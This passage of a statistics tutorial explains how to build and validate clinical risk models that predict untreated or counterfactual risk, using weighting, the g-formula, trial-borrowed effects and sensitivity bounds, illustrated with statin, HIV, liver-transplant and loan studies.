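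In the heart attack example, half of the patients started the drug, so the numerator is 0.5 for everyone. An untreated patient who got worse has a weight of $0.5/0.2=2.5$, and an untreated stable patient has a weight of $0.5/0.8=0.625$. For treated patients, the two weights are swapped. After weighting, the treated and untreated groups each represent 250 worse and 250 stable patients, so they can be compared fairly. If the drug halves the risk, the modeller finds a risk of 25% without it and 12.5% with it.

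The modeller then fits a weighted outcome model, such as

$$\operatorname{logit} P(Y=1 \mid X_0, A_0,\dots,A_K) = \beta_0 + \beta_X X_0 + \sum_{k=0}^{K} \beta_k A_k$$

where the logit is the logarithm of the odds. Setting every $A_k$ to 0 gives the untreated risk, and setting every $A_k$ to 1 gives the risk with continuous treatment. Later measurements such as $X_1$ do not appear in this model, because the weights have already dealt with them as confounders.

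Sperrin and colleagues tested the method on simulated patients, half of whom were on treatment at each visit. In one version, 29.2% of patients had a risk above a 40% treatment threshold according to the marginal structural model. The figure was 14.9% with a model built from people untreated at the start, and only 2.9% with a model that ignored treatment. The simulation had no unmeasured confounders, so these results show how the method performs in favourable conditions.

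Among 2,974,812 patients in England who were not taking statins at the outset, the marginal structural model put 26.2% above the 10% risk threshold for statins, compared with 22.6% for an ordinary model. Statins probably explain only a small part of this gap, because just 5.7% of the patients started one and the model estimated that statins cut the odds of cardiovascular disease by about 10%. The gap may also reflect weighting for people who left the database, which only the marginal structural model used. The estimated 10% reduction in odds is suspiciously small, since trials suggest a reduction in risk of about 25%. The model's weights may have missed some of the reasons why doctors prescribed statins.

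The outcome model must also describe the treatment effect correctly. In the dialysis data, the benefit of a transplant seemed to change over time, so van Geloven and colleagues let it change after three and eight years. They estimated the untreated risk both by censoring patients at transplantation and by modelling the transplant's effect, each with and without weights. The weights, based on repeated records of other illnesses, body mass index (BMI) and blood calcium, made little difference.

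### Simulating everyone's future

The g-formula extends the nested average for two visits, given earlier, to any number of visits, and uses no weights. Dickerman, Dahabreh and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting counterfactual risks under hypothetical treatment strategies*, used it to predict deaths among 6,707 American veterans with HIV. None had taken antiretroviral drugs before, and all had a reduced count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. Over five years, 994 died.

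The researchers first fitted models of how each patient's CD4 count, amount of virus in the blood and risk of death changed from month to month, given the patient's history and treatment. Starting from each veteran's real baseline data, they then simulated the following 60 months. For each month, they drew new measurements from the fitted models, assigned treatment according to a fixed strategy, and simulated whether the patient died. Finally, they fitted an ordinary prediction model to the simulated deaths, using only baseline characteristics as predictors.

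They did this for three strategies: treating everyone at once, waiting until the CD4 count fell below 350 or the patient developed AIDS, and never treating. For a patient with an average age, CD4 count and viral load, no hepatitis C and no HIV diagnosis in the past year, their published coefficients imply these five-year risks of death:

| Treatment | Approximate risk of death |
|---|---|
| As in the records | 18% |
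| Immediate | 13% |
| At a CD4 count below 350 or AIDS | 14% |
| Never | 31% |

A model fitted to the original records predicted too many deaths under the two strategies that used treatment and too few under no treatment. Low CD4 counts were also more strongly linked to death under no treatment. Treatment had weakened that link in the records, so raising everyone's predicted risk by the same amount would not have corrected the model.

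Dickerman and colleagues also simulated patients under the treatment pattern in the real data, and their original model performed about as well on these patients as on the real ones. This suggests that the monthly models fitted the records reasonably well, but it cannot show that they included every confounder. The method needs a model for each confounder that changes over time, and small errors can build up over 60 simulated months. It also cannot predict the effect of a drug that nobody in the records took. Dickerman and colleagues propose it as a stopgap for when treatment policy changes, since a hospital would otherwise wait five years for new data on five-year risk.

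### Borrowing the effect from trials

In the heart attack example, suppose the records show who started the drug but not who got worse. None of the methods above can then recover the 25% untreated risk. But we can still calculate it if a trial has shown that the drug halves everyone's risk. There were 80 heart attacks among the untreated patients and 85 among the treated ones. Without the drug, the treated patients would have had 170, for a total of 250 heart attacks among 1,000 people, or 25%.

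The modeller needs the right treatment effect, but doesn't need to know why doctors treated some people and not others. If the modeller assumed the drug cut risk by only a quarter, the estimate would be 19%.

Xu, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction of Cardiovascular Disease Risk Accounting for Future Initiation of Statin Treatment*, applied this idea to 1,678,727 people in England, of whom 237,806 started statins during follow-up. They split the records of those who started statins at the date of the first prescription. For the period after that date, they fixed the effect of statins at a 25% reduction in risk, the figure from trials, and they estimated the rest of the model from the data. They then predicted untreated risk by leaving out the statin effect.

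The correction modestly raised the average ten-year risk, from 17.3% to 18.5% among 65-year-old men and from 9.9% to 10.4% among women of that age. Few people crossed the 10% treatment threshold. The method assumes that statins help everyone equally from the day they start taking them, which isn't true of people who stop taking their pills.

A trial usually reports a drug's average effect across all participants, but the model needs the effect among people with the same characteristics. For odds ratios and hazard ratios, the two effects can differ even if the drug works equally well for everyone.

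### How much does the method matter?

The methods differ in the records they need and in how they can fail:

| Method | Records needed | What must be right | Use of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome model for the untreated | Confounders at the time of prediction | The outcome model | Ignores treated people |
| Censoring with weights | Confounders at every visit until treatment starts | The model of who starts treatment | Ignores follow-up after treatment starts; large weights make it unstable |
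| Marginal structural model | Confounders, treatment and outcomes throughout | The model of who starts treatment and the form of its effect | Uses all follow-up, but large weights make it unstable |
| G-formula | Confounders, treatment and outcomes throughout | Models of the outcome and of every changing confounder | Usually more precise than weighting |
| Effect from trials | Treatment dates and outcomes | The size of the effect in these patients | Uses all follow-up without weights |

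The choice of approach sometimes makes little difference. In *Accounting for time‐dependent treatment use when developing a prognostic model* (2019), Pajouheshnia, Schuster and colleagues tried seven approaches on 1,906 patients, 325 of whom started beta-blockers, a type of heart drug. They concluded that weighted censoring and marginal structural models had the best theoretical properties. But excluding the people who started the drug raised predictions by only 1% on average compared with ignoring treatment, and the models performed almost equally well.

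The choice mattered much more in New Zealand. Lin, Poppe and colleagues (2024), in *Making predictions under interventions*, refitted the PREDICT equations to 453,451 people and compared three ways of predicting five-year cardiovascular risk after a change in treatment or habits. One was to edit the input, for example by switching "current smoker" to "ex-smoker". Another was to estimate the effect by inverse probability weighting among the 110,250 people who had another assessment within two years, with extra weights to represent those who did not return. The third was to multiply the original risk by an effect from published reviews. These are the median risks:

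| Change | Original risk | Edited input | Weighting | Published effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quitting smoking | 3.89% | 2.46% | 2.73% | 2.84% |
| Starting blood-pressure drugs | 3.91% | 3.93% | 4.53% | 2.85% |
| Lowering blood pressure without drugs | 4.88% | 3.68% | 4.54% | 3.18% |
| Starting cholesterol drugs | 2.79% | 1.99% | 2.85% | 2.09% |
| Lowering cholesterol without drugs | 3.06% | 2.24% | 2.78% | 2.29% |

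The three estimates for smoking are close, but their agreement offers little reassurance because only 2,019 of the 18,258 smokers in the weighted analysis had quit. The estimated relative risk was 0.70, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 1.20, so the data are compatible with anything from a large benefit to some harm.

Weighting made blood-pressure drugs look harmful, with a relative risk of 1.16, whereas the published reviews give 0.73. Lin and colleagues call the harm implausible and attribute it to confounders they had not fully adjusted for. Their analysis adjusted for age, diabetes, blood pressure and other recorded characteristics, but doctors probably had further reasons for prescribing the drugs. When an intervention has been tested in good trials, the published effect seems safer to use than an estimate from weighting.

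Even with the published effects, Lin and colleagues did not get the correct absolute risks, because they multiplied the effects by the risk under current care instead of the untreated risk. Xu and colleagues' approach avoids this by first removing the effect of treatment drop-in.

### When the patient comes back

A model with a fixed trial effect can still underestimate risk at a patient's next visit. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* illustrates this with Jane, a 65-year-old with diabetes and a systolic blood pressure of 140. The model predicts a ten-year cardiovascular risk of 17.25% without blood-pressure drugs and 12.79% with them. She starts the drugs and returns three months later with a blood pressure of 120. The model now predicts a risk of 11.05% on the drugs, although she has only done what the first prediction assumed. It counts the benefit twice,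 once because she takes the drugs and again because her blood pressure is lower.

One solution is to keep using her blood pressure from before treatment. Her risks then stay at about 13% with the drugs and 17.5% without them. But more than a third of the people already on the drugs had no pre-treatment reading in the records, and the approach gets unwieldy when several treatments affect several risk factors.

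To handle many interventions, the researchers built a model in which drugs, diet and exercise act through blood pressure, cholesterol and BMI. They fixed the effects of these three risk factors using published evidence. For example, each extra point of blood pressure multiplies the hazard, or rate of cardiovascular events, by 1.025. Fixing the effects made the predictions less accurate, because a coefficient in an ordinary model also reflects characteristics missing from the records, and setting it to its causal value loses that information. In an ordinary model, the coefficient for blood-pressure drugs often even has the wrong sign, as if the drugs raised risk. This happens in the PREDICT equations.

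The two-component model gets this information back by separating the first prediction from later changes. Its baseline component is a prediction model with freely estimated coefficients, adjusted for people who started or stopped drugs during follow-up. Its intervention component uses the fixed causal effects. On the scale of the logarithm of the hazard, the prediction at visit $k$ is

$$b(M_0, Z_k) + \beta^{\top}(M_k - M_0)$$

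Here $M_0$ contains the blood pressure, cholesterol and BMI from the first visit, $M_k$ contains their current or proposed values, $Z_k$ contains other characteristics such as age, and $\beta$ contains the causal effects. At the first visit the second term is zero, so the patient gets the ordinary prediction.

Jane's baseline risk in this model is 16.88%. Lowering her blood pressure by 20 points multiplies her hazard by $1.025^{-20}$, or about 0.61, which reduces her risk to 10.74%. If she instead loses weight and returns with her BMI down by 5 and her cholesterol down by 1 mmol/L, her risk is 12.80%. The doctor can then calculate how much drugs would change that risk.

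The baseline component predicts a patient's risk if she continues her current treatment. Jane takes neither statins nor blood-pressure drugs, so this is her risk without those drugs, but it is not an untreated risk for someone already taking them.

The model also treats the first visit as special, which may not be justified. Two patients with the same blood pressure today can get different predictions because their readings at the first visit differed. A new clinic needs those old readings, and if they are lost it has to start again from a new baseline. The model also attributes every later change in a risk factor to an intervention, even when blood pressure drifts upwards by itself. It assumes that a 10-point fall in blood pressure has the same effect through that pathway whether it came from a pill or from exercise.

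## How can predictions be checked against outcomes that never happened?

Researchers normally test a risk model by comparing its predictions with what happened to a new group of people. For a model of untreated risk, the outcome they need is missing for everyone who received treatment. Keogh and van Geloven write in *Prediction Under Interventions* (2024) that none of the 13 studies in the 2021 scoping review had assessed how well the predictions performed. Lin and colleagues, who wrote the review, put it more mildly, saying that the studies had sidestepped the problem by measuring error on the outcomes that did occur. They called validation the field's most pressing problem. Error on the outcomes that occurred shows how well a model predicts risk under current care, which can be a poor guide to how well it predicts untreated risk.

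### Three checks on the same 1,000 people

In the earlier example, 420 of 1,000 people took a drug that halved their risk of a hospital stay. Suppose a model correctly predicts an untreated risk of 30% for severe patients and 10% for mild ones. Its predictions add up to 180 hospital stays.

A researcher could compare the model's predictions with everyone's recorded outcomes. The model predicted 180 hospital stays and there were 129, so the ratio of observed to expected events (the O/E ratio) is 129/180, or 0.72. A ratio below 1 normally means that a model overestimates risk, but here the model is right and the drug prevented the other 51 stays.

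Another option is to test the model only on the 580 untreated people. It predicts 78 hospital stays among them, and 78 occurred, a ratio of 1.00. A third option is to reweight those 580 people as before, counting each severe patient as four and each mild patient as 1.25. This gives 180 observed stays and 180 predicted stays, again a ratio of 1.00.

The check on untreated people works for this model because its predictions use severity, the only thing that influenced treatment. It can fail for models that use less information:

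| Predictions | All outcomes | Untreated only | Untreated, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% if severe, 10% if mild | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 22% if older, 14% if younger | 0.72 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| 18% for everyone | 0.72 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 18.75% if severe, 9% if mild | 1.00 | 1.26 | 1.40 |

The second row is the model for a clinic without a scanner. Its risks are correct for older and younger patients in general, but the untreated patients in each age group are mostly mild cases, so it seems to overestimate risk. The same happens to the model that gives everyone the average untreated risk of 18%. The last row, an ordinary model of risk under current care, looks perfect when checked against all outcomes, although 40% more people would go to hospital without the drug than it predicts.

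Testing on all outcomes, or only on the untreated, also underestimates the correct model's discrimination. Its AUC would be 0.66 if nobody took the drug, but it is 0.60 on all outcomes and 0.62 on the untreated. The first is too low because the drug prevented many hospital stays among severe patients, which makes them look more like mild ones. The second is too low because few of the untreated patients are severe, so there are few to tell apart from the mild ones. Reweighting gives the correct AUC of 0.66.

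### The weighted measures

Let $\hat r_i$ be the model's predicted untreated risk for person $i$, and let $w_i=I(A_i=0)/\hat P(A_i=0\mid X_i)$ be the person's inverse probability weight, which is zero for treated people. The weighted O/E ratio is

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i Y_i}{\sum_i \hat r_i}$$

The denominator includes treated people because the model also makes predictions for them. The ratio can equal 1 even when predictions are wrong, if risks that are too high for some people offset risks that are too low for others. Researchers therefore also sort people by predicted risk into groups, often ten, and compare the average prediction in each group with the weighted frequency of the outcome. This checks *counterfactual calibration*, the agreement between predicted risks and how often the outcome would occur if everyone went untreated.

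A model can pass that test and still be of little use. The one that gives everyone 18% is well calibrated but cannot rank patients at all. The weighted c-index measures how well a model would rank people if nobody received treatment:

$$\frac{\sum_{i\neq j} w_i w_j\, I(\hat r_i>\hat r_j)\,I(Y_i=1,\,Y_j=0)}{\sum_{i\neq j} w_i w_j\, I(Y_i=1,\,Y_j=0)}$$

Like the AUC, it compares pairs of people, one with the outcome and one without. Ties count as half. Each pair is weighted by the product of the two people's weights, so a severe patient who went to hospital, paired with a mild patient who did not, counts as $4\times1.25=5$ pairs.

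The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, so lower scores are better. Its weighted version is

$$\frac1n\sum_i w_i\,(Y_i-\hat r_i)^2$$

On all outcomes, the correct model in the example scores 0.115 and the model of risk under current care scores 0.110. Lower is better, so a researcher would choose the wrong model. With weights, the correct model scores better, at 0.138 versus 0.143. The AUC can't distinguish the two models because both rank severe patients above mild ones.

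Weighting worsens the correct model's score from 0.115 to 0.138 only because hospital stays are more common without the drug and therefore harder to predict. Researchers often report a scaled Brier score, which compares the model with one that predicts the average risk for everyone.

Calculating the weights requires fitting a propensity model to the new data, since the doctors in those records may have chosen treatments differently from those in the development data. The new data must also contain every confounder, including any that the finished model doesn't use. For example, a clinic without a scanner can use the age model but can't test it on its own records, because they lack the scan results.

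When treatment can start later, Keogh and van Geloven apply weighted censoring to the new data. Each person's weight depends on how long she had to stay untreated before her outcome was known. A patient with an 80% chance of going untreated at the first visit counts as 1.25 people if she has a heart attack before the second. Her chance of treatment at the second visit doesn't affect this weight. The same method works for other courses of treatment, such as starting immediately and never stopping, if enough people in the data followed them.

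### An estimator that tolerates one wrong model

Weighting gives wrong answers if the propensity model is wrong. The alternative is to model the error itself. Let $h(X)$ be the average squared error of the predictions among untreated people with characteristics $X$, and let $\hat h(X)$ be an estimate of it. A researcher can average $\hat h(X)$ over everyone, treated or not, but the result is wrong if $\hat h$ is wrong. Boyer and colleagues combine the two in a doubly robust estimator of the Brier score:

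$$\frac1n\sum_i\Big[\hat h(X_i)+w_i\big\{(Y_i-\hat r_i)^2-\hat h(X_i)\big\}\Big]$$

This has the same form as the doubly robust estimator of untreated risk, with squared errors in place of outcomes. In a large sample, it is off by

$$E\!\left[\big(h(X)-\hat h(X)\big)\left(\frac{P(A=0\mid X)}{\hat P(A=0\mid X)}-1\right)\right]$$

This is the product of the errors in $\hat h$ and the propensity model, so it is zero if either is right and small if both are nearly right. If $\hat h$ is 10% too low for everyone and the weights are 10% too large, the estimate is off by only 1%. Researchers can therefore use flexible machine-learning methods for both, even though these methods need a lot of data to become accurate.

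For an outcome coded 0 or 1, estimating $\hat h$ requires only an ordinary outcome model $\hat\mu(X)$ for the untreated, because $\hat h(X)=\hat\mu(X)(1-2\hat r)+\hat r^2$. The check becomes circular if a researcher fills in the missing outcomes with the model being tested, because the model is then compared with its own predictions. The weighted term guards against this by using the observed outcomes of untreated people.

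Coston and colleagues apply the same correction to calibration and to the error rates of a model that flags people as high risk. They tested it on 100,000 simulated cases in which 55% of people received a treatment that cut risk by 90%. The outcome occurred in 17% of cases, but it would have occurred in 40% without treatment. On the recorded outcomes, an ordinary model looked better than a model of untreated risk. On the doubly robust check, the model of untreated risk looked better, in agreement with the simulated truth.

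### How well do the checks work?

Simulations are useful here because the researcher can generate everyone's outcome without treatment and so knows the right answer. Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues (2017), in *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model*, simulated groups of 1,000 people in 15 scenarios, with 10,000 repeats of each. In the four scenarios below, half of the people received a treatment that halved their odds of the outcome. The model under test was correct on average, so its true O/E ratio was 1.00. Each cell gives the O/E ratio followed by the c-index:

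| Who received treatment | True values | All outcomes | Untreated only | Untreated, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People chosen at random | 1.00, 0.67 | 0.79, 0.66 | 1.00, 0.67 | 1.00, 0.67 |
| Mostly people at higher risk | 1.00, 0.67 | 0.76, 0.63 | 1.01, 0.65 | 1.00, 0.66 |
| Nearly everyone above an 18% risk | 1.00, 0.67 | 0.72, 0.59 | 1.01, 0.60 | 0.98, 0.57 |
| Mostly people at higher risk, with a strong unrecorded predictor | 1.00, 0.62 | 0.76, 0.61 | 0.39, 0.57 | 0.38, 0.57 |

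When treatment was random, dropping the treated people was enough. When doctors were more likely to treat people at higher risk, weighting came closest to the truth, though it was only slightly better than dropping the treated people.

The strict 18% threshold nearly violated positivity, because hardly anyone at high risk went untreated. The O/E ratio averaged 0.98 across repeats, but its standard deviation was 0.44, so a single study could easily have found 0.6 or 1.4. Capping the largest weights reduced the standard deviation to 0.17 but left the c-index at 0.60. Near-violations of positivity are a serious problem for models like QRISK3, because treatment guidelines that use a risk threshold push doctors to treat almost everyone above it.

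In the last scenario, both the patients' risk and their treatment depended strongly on a variable missing from the records. The untreated patients had unusually low values of it, so they did far better than the model predicted. A researcher who trusted the weighted ratio of 0.38 would have rejected a model that was right on average, and ignoring treatment altogether would have misled them less.

Pajouheshnia and colleagues also considered adjusting the model to the new data before testing it, either by shifting all its predictions up or down or by adding treatment as a predictor. They advise against both because either adjustment would correct for the treatment but also correct the model's own mistakes, which the test is supposed to find.

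In all these simulations, the model under test had the correct form. Boyer and colleagues asked whether the weighted check also works for a model that doesn't. They simulated a continuous outcome that followed a curve, and a treatment that about half the people received. They then fitted curves and straight lines to the data, each with an ordinary regression and with a regression weighted to predict the untreated outcome. These are the average squared errors:

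| Model | All outcomes | Untreated, reweighted | True error without treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve, ordinary | 2.9 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Curve, weighted | 5.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Straight line, ordinary | 16.8 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| Straight line, weighted | 19.5 | 15.0 | 15.0 |

Checking predictions against all outcomes led to the wrong choice of regression for both shapes. The weighted check gave the true error every time, even for the straight lines, which could not fit the data well. It requires a correct propensity model but no assumptions about the model being tested, so researchers can also use it on an existing score that was not designed to predict untreated risk.

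The choice of check also matters during development, because modellers often fit many versions of a model and keep the one with the lowest error on data they set aside. If they measure error on all outcomes, including those of treated patients, they will tend to keep a version that predicts risk under current care, even if every version was meant to predict untreated risk.

In another simulation, Boyer and colleagues deliberately used wrong models in the check itself. The true AUC was 0.784, and the check against all outcomes gave 0.742. Weighting with a wrong propensity model gave 0.762. The doubly robust estimate stayed between 0.782 and 0.784 when either the propensity model or the outcome model was wrong, but it varied more from sample to sample than the estimate from the outcome model alone.

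Keogh and van Geloven tested their method for checking predictions when treatment can start at any visit. It correctly estimated the performance of a good model and detected risk predictions that were too high for everyone or based on an inaccurate measurement. Testing only on people who stayed untreated made the good model look badly calibrated and better at ranking people by risk than it was. In Pajouheshnia and colleagues' simulations, testing only on untreated people made ranking look worse, so researchers can't assume they know whether this approach will overstate or understate how well a model ranks people.

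They then deliberately violated the assumptions. This biased the weighted measures, calibration more than discrimination, but they were still closer to the truth than the shortcut in 58 of 64 comparisons.

### Heart disease without statins

Boyer and colleagues applied the checks to their models of heart disease and stroke risk. The data came from the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis (MESA), which recruited 6,814 people in six American communities between 2000 and 2002. Of these, 4,149 were eligible for the analysis, and 288 of them had a heart attack or stroke or died of heart disease during ten years of follow-up. The researchers used half of the data to fit an ordinary model and a model weighted to predict risk without statins, both with the same predictors. They tested the models on the other half:

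| Check | Brier score, ordinary | Brier score, statin-free | AUC, ordinary | AUC, statin-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | 0.069 | 0.072 | 0.710 | 0.708 |
| Outcome model | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.719 | 0.727 |
| Weighting | 0.109 | 0.099 | 0.753 | 0.778 |
| Doubly robust | 0.090 | 0.087 | 0.740 | 0.751 |

The ordinary model does slightly better on the recorded outcomes, and the statin-free model does better on all three estimates of performance without statins. The calibration plot points the same way, since the ordinary model generally underestimated the risk without statins. But the advantage is small. On the doubly robust check, the Brier scores differ by 0.003, and each has a standard error of at least 0.005. (The article's text describes the AUCs without statins as lower than those on the recorded outcomes, but its table shows them to be higher.)

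The three estimates should agree if the models behind them are right. They differ by two or three standard errors, and Boyer and colleagues conclude that at least one of those models is probably wrong. The weighted estimate looks the most doubtful. It puts the ordinary model's Brier score 58% higher without statins than with current statin use. If statins cut risk by about a quarter, as trials suggest, taking them away from a group in which everyone used them would raise the number of events by about a third, and the Brier score by about that much at most. The rise should be smaller here because only some of the participants took statins.

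### Who should get a liver?

Keogh and van Geloven applied their method to 43,190 people who joined the American waiting list for a liver transplant between January 2014 and April 2019. When a donor liver becomes available, doctors would like to know each candidate's risk with a transplant now and without one at any time. The outcome was death, or removal from the list because the patient had become too ill, within three years. They built the models on a random 70% of the data and tested them on the rest:

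| | No transplant | Transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted three-year risk | 54.1% | 11.7% |
| O/E ratio | 0.983 | 1.060 |
| C-index | 0.749 | 0.561 |

Both models' predictions are about right on average, though the no-transplant model's low predictions tended to be too low and its high ones too high. The no-transplant model ranks patients by risk fairly well, but the transplant model does little better than chance, and its predictions cover a narrow range. If doctors ranked candidates by how much a transplant would lower their risk, the ranking would therefore depend mostly on their risk without one.

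A single check against the recorded outcomes could not have shown this contrast, because it would have mixed the transplant predictions for people who received a liver with the no-transplant predictions for people who did not.

### Software

Until recently, researchers had to program these checks themselves. *ipeval* (van Egeraat, Keogh and van Geloven) describes a free package for the statistical language R that calculates the weighted AUC, Brier score, O/E ratio and calibration plot. The package handles yes-or-no outcomes and times until an event. The first version, released in May 2026 (van Egeraat, 2026), compared only two treatment options, but an August update (van Egeraat, van Geloven and Keogh, 2026) allows more. Both versions cover treatment decisions made at a single point in time. A development version on the package site R-universe adds a function for treatment sustained over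 several visits.

The package's guide includes a simulated example in which a treatment helps patients but doctors give it mostly to those at higher risk. A naive model that doesn't account for how doctors choose patients predicts that treatment raises everyone's risk, so a doctor who followed it would treat nobody. On 10,000 new patients, the naive model still predicted the recorded outcomes better than a properly adjusted model, with an AUC of 0.764 against 0.739 and a better Brier score. When van Egeraat and colleagues used weights to check predictions of untreated risk, the naive model's O/E ratio was 1.25 and the adjusted model's was 1.01. Both models had a weighted AUC of 0.755 because, with treatment set to "no" for everyone, they ranked patients by the one remaining predictor. Only the calibration and the Brier score showed the naive model's error.

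When the package runs a check, it prints the assumptions behind the result, including the assumption that the weights account for all confounding, which it cannot test.

### When the model and the check share a blind spot

Suppose nobody had recorded severity in the 1,000-person example. A modeller would see only that 78 of 580 untreated people went to hospital, and would predict a risk of 13.4% for everyone. A researcher checking this model on the same kind of records would have no reason to weight some untreated people more than others. Each would count as 1,000/580, or about 1.72 people, which gives an estimate of 134 hospital stays if all 1,000 people went untreated. The model also predicts 134, so its O/E ratio is a perfect 1.00, even though the true risk without treatment is 18%.

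New data do not help if they also fail to record the confounder and doctors used it in the same way to choose treatments. The liver models have this problem because their development and test data came from one registry. If surgeons passed over some candidates for reasons that the registry doesn't record, the same omission affects both the predictions and the weights.

Models that borrow a treatment effect from trials can have a similar problem. In *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, the researchers tested their model against outcomes they had adjusted with the same causal effects they had built into it. They point out that this tests the predicted risks only if those effects are correct. To check the effects themselves, they suggest repeating the test with larger and smaller effects, and comparing the results with those of Keogh and van Geloven's method, which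 relies on different assumptions.

Randomised trials offer a more independent check. Because treatment is assigned at random, researchers can compare predicted untreated risks directly with outcomes in the untreated group, as long as few people in that group start treatment later. But Keogh and van Geloven note that trials are often small, short and limited to certain kinds of patients. A trial that is unsuitable for testing predicted risks can still show that an estimated treatment effect is wrong, as published evidence did for the blood-pressure drugs that Lin and colleagues studied in New Zealand.

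## How much can the answer change if the assumptions fail?

In the 1,000-person example, exchangeability means that the 420 people who took the drug would have fared like untreated people of the same severity if they hadn't taken it. In that case, 102 of them would have gone to hospital without the drug. But if doctors had given it to the frailest patients for reasons they never wrote down, the number might have been 150. The records would look the same either way, so no test on them can distinguish the two cases, however many patients they cover. A modeller can still work out how much the answer could change.

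### From no assumptions to mild ones

Of the 580 untreated people, 78 went to hospital. If none of the 420 treated people would have gone to hospital without the drug, the untreated risk is 78 in 1,000, or 7.8%. If all of them would have, the risk is 498 in 1,000, or 49.8%. The gap between these worst-case bounds equals the proportion of people treated, here 42%, so collecting more records of the same kind will not narrow it.

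We can narrow the bounds a little if we know that the drug never causes a hospital admission. In that case, the 51 treated people who were admitted would also have been admitted without it, which raises the lower bound to 12.9%.

Knowing how the doctors chose whom to treat helps more. They probably gave the drug to people they were worried about, so we might assume that the treated people's risk without the drug was between 1 and 1.5 times that of untreated people with the same severity. Their risk without it would then be 30–45% for severe patients and 10–15% for mild ones, and between 102 and 153 of the 420 would have gone to hospital. Adding the 78 untreated people who did go gives an overall untreated risk between 18% and 23.1%.

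Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, turn this reasoning into a general method. For the untreated risk, their starting point is

$$P(Y_0=1 \mid X) = P(Y=1 \mid X, A=0) + P(A=1 \mid X)\,\delta(X)$$

where $\delta(X)$ is the difference in untreated risk between treated and untreated people with the same recorded characteristics. Exchangeability sets $\delta(X)$ to zero, and the worst-case bounds let it take any possible value. The modeller chooses a range in between. With a ratio of up to 1.5, the risk is 30–41% for a severe patient but only 10–11% for a mild one, because doctors treated three-quarters of the severe patients and a fifth of the mild ones. The answer is least certain for the kind of patient whom doctors usually treat.

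The limit of 1.5 is a judgement. A modeller can instead calculate how large the ratio would have to be to change a decision. Suppose a clinic treats anyone whose untreated risk is above 15%. The untreated risk for mild patients would exceed 15% only if the treated ones had been more than 3.5 times as likely to need hospital as the untreated ones. Clinicians may be able to judge whether that is plausible.

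Other data can also set the range. One option is a *proxy outcome*, which is related to the missing outcome and recorded for everyone. For example, a mortgage lender may know whether rejected applicants defaulted on a credit card. Rambachan and colleagues assume that card defaults match mortgage defaults as often among rejected applicants as among accepted ones. Another option is an *instrument*, which affects the decision but is unrelated to the person's risk. Suppose chance determines which doctor a patient sees, and one doctor treats only 10% of patients. If 17% of that doctor's untreated patients go to hospital, the worst-case bounds on the risk without treatment are 15.3% and 25.3%. These bounds apply to every doctor's patients because chance made the groups alike.

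The same ranges also make measures of a model's performance uncertain. The model that predicts 30% for severe patients and 10% for mild ones had a perfect O/E ratio of 1.00 under exchangeability. If exchangeability can fail by a ratio of up to 1.5, the model's O/E ratio could be as high as 1.28, and its Brier score could be between 0.138 and 0.161.

Some measures are harder to bound. Suppose the model flags severe patients, and a researcher wants to know what proportion it flags of the people who would go to hospital if untreated. Under exchangeability, the proportion is 67%. It is highest, at 73%, if the treated severe patients were unusually frail and the treated mild ones were not, and lowest, at 65%, in the reverse case. Checking only the cases where everyone is at the low end or everyone is at the high end would miss both limits, so Rambachan and colleagues search over all the combinations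 and estimate the bounds with doubly robust methods.

### Loans that nobody took out

Rambachan and colleagues applied the method to 372,346 applications for personal loans from Commonwealth Bank of Australia between July 2017 and July 2019. Rambachan (2026) lists the paper as forthcoming in *The Review of Economics and Statistics*; the figures below come from the May 2024 draft. About a third of the applications led to a loan, and 2.0% of those loans defaulted within five months. For the other applications, either the bank refused or the applicant turned down the offer, perhaps because another bank had made a better one. Without any assumptions, the default rate if everyone had borrowed could be anywhere from 0.7% to about 67%.

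The researchers assumed instead that applicants without a loan were between 1 and 2 times as likely to default as similar applicants with one. They compared an ordinary score, built from funded loans only, with a cautious score that used the upper bound on each applicant's risk. If the bank funded only the safest third of applications, switching scores would change the decision on 10.1% of applications.

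The ordinary score had an AUC of 0.637 if funding was unrelated to unrecorded risk. With a ratio of up to 1.5, the AUC could be between 0.575 and 0.705, so the score may be poor or fairly useful.

They also asked whether the score was less accurate for poorer applicants. Its error was 0.169 for applicants below the median income and 0.136 for those above it. The ranges for the two groups start to overlap only at a ratio of 1.69, so anyone who wants to dismiss the gap has to argue that people without loans were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar borrowers. (The paper calls these figures mean squared errors, but they look like square roots. Giving everyone a 2% risk would produce a mean squared error of about 0.02, and the square root of that is 0.14.)

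The gap may be a poor measure of how well the score works for poorer people. This kind of error rises with the default rate, so it would be larger for a group that defaults more often even if the score ranked both groups equally well. The AUCs were almost the same, at 0.616 for poorer applicants and 0.603 for richer ones.

### When the recorded outcome is wrong

Recorded outcomes, which we have so far treated as correct, are often proxies for what the modeller cares about, and treatment can change how accurate those proxies are. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, reanalysed data on an algorithm that helped to choose patients for a programme of extra medical care. The algorithm predicted the cost of care as a proxy for medical need. Among patients outside the programme, cost wrongly indicated high need for 37% of those without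 high need and missed 39% of those with it. Among enrolled patients, these error rates were 64% and 13%.

Guerdan and colleagues suggest that enrolled patients cost more because staff watched them more closely. Part of the difference may come from how the programme chose its patients, since the algorithm favoured people with high predicted costs.

If the error rates are known, the correction is simple. Let $q$ be the recorded risk under a given treatment, $r$ the true risk, $\alpha$ the false positive rate and $\beta$ the proportion of real events that the records miss. Then

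$$q = (1-\beta)\,r + \alpha\,(1-r) \qquad\text{so}\qquad r = \frac{q-\alpha}{1-\alpha-\beta}$$

Suppose the records in the 1,000-person example miss a fifth of hospital stays among untreated people, who sometimes go to other hospitals, but none among treated people. The true untreated risk is then 22.5%, not the recorded 18%. The risk with the drug is 9%, so the drug cuts risk by 60% rather than 50%.

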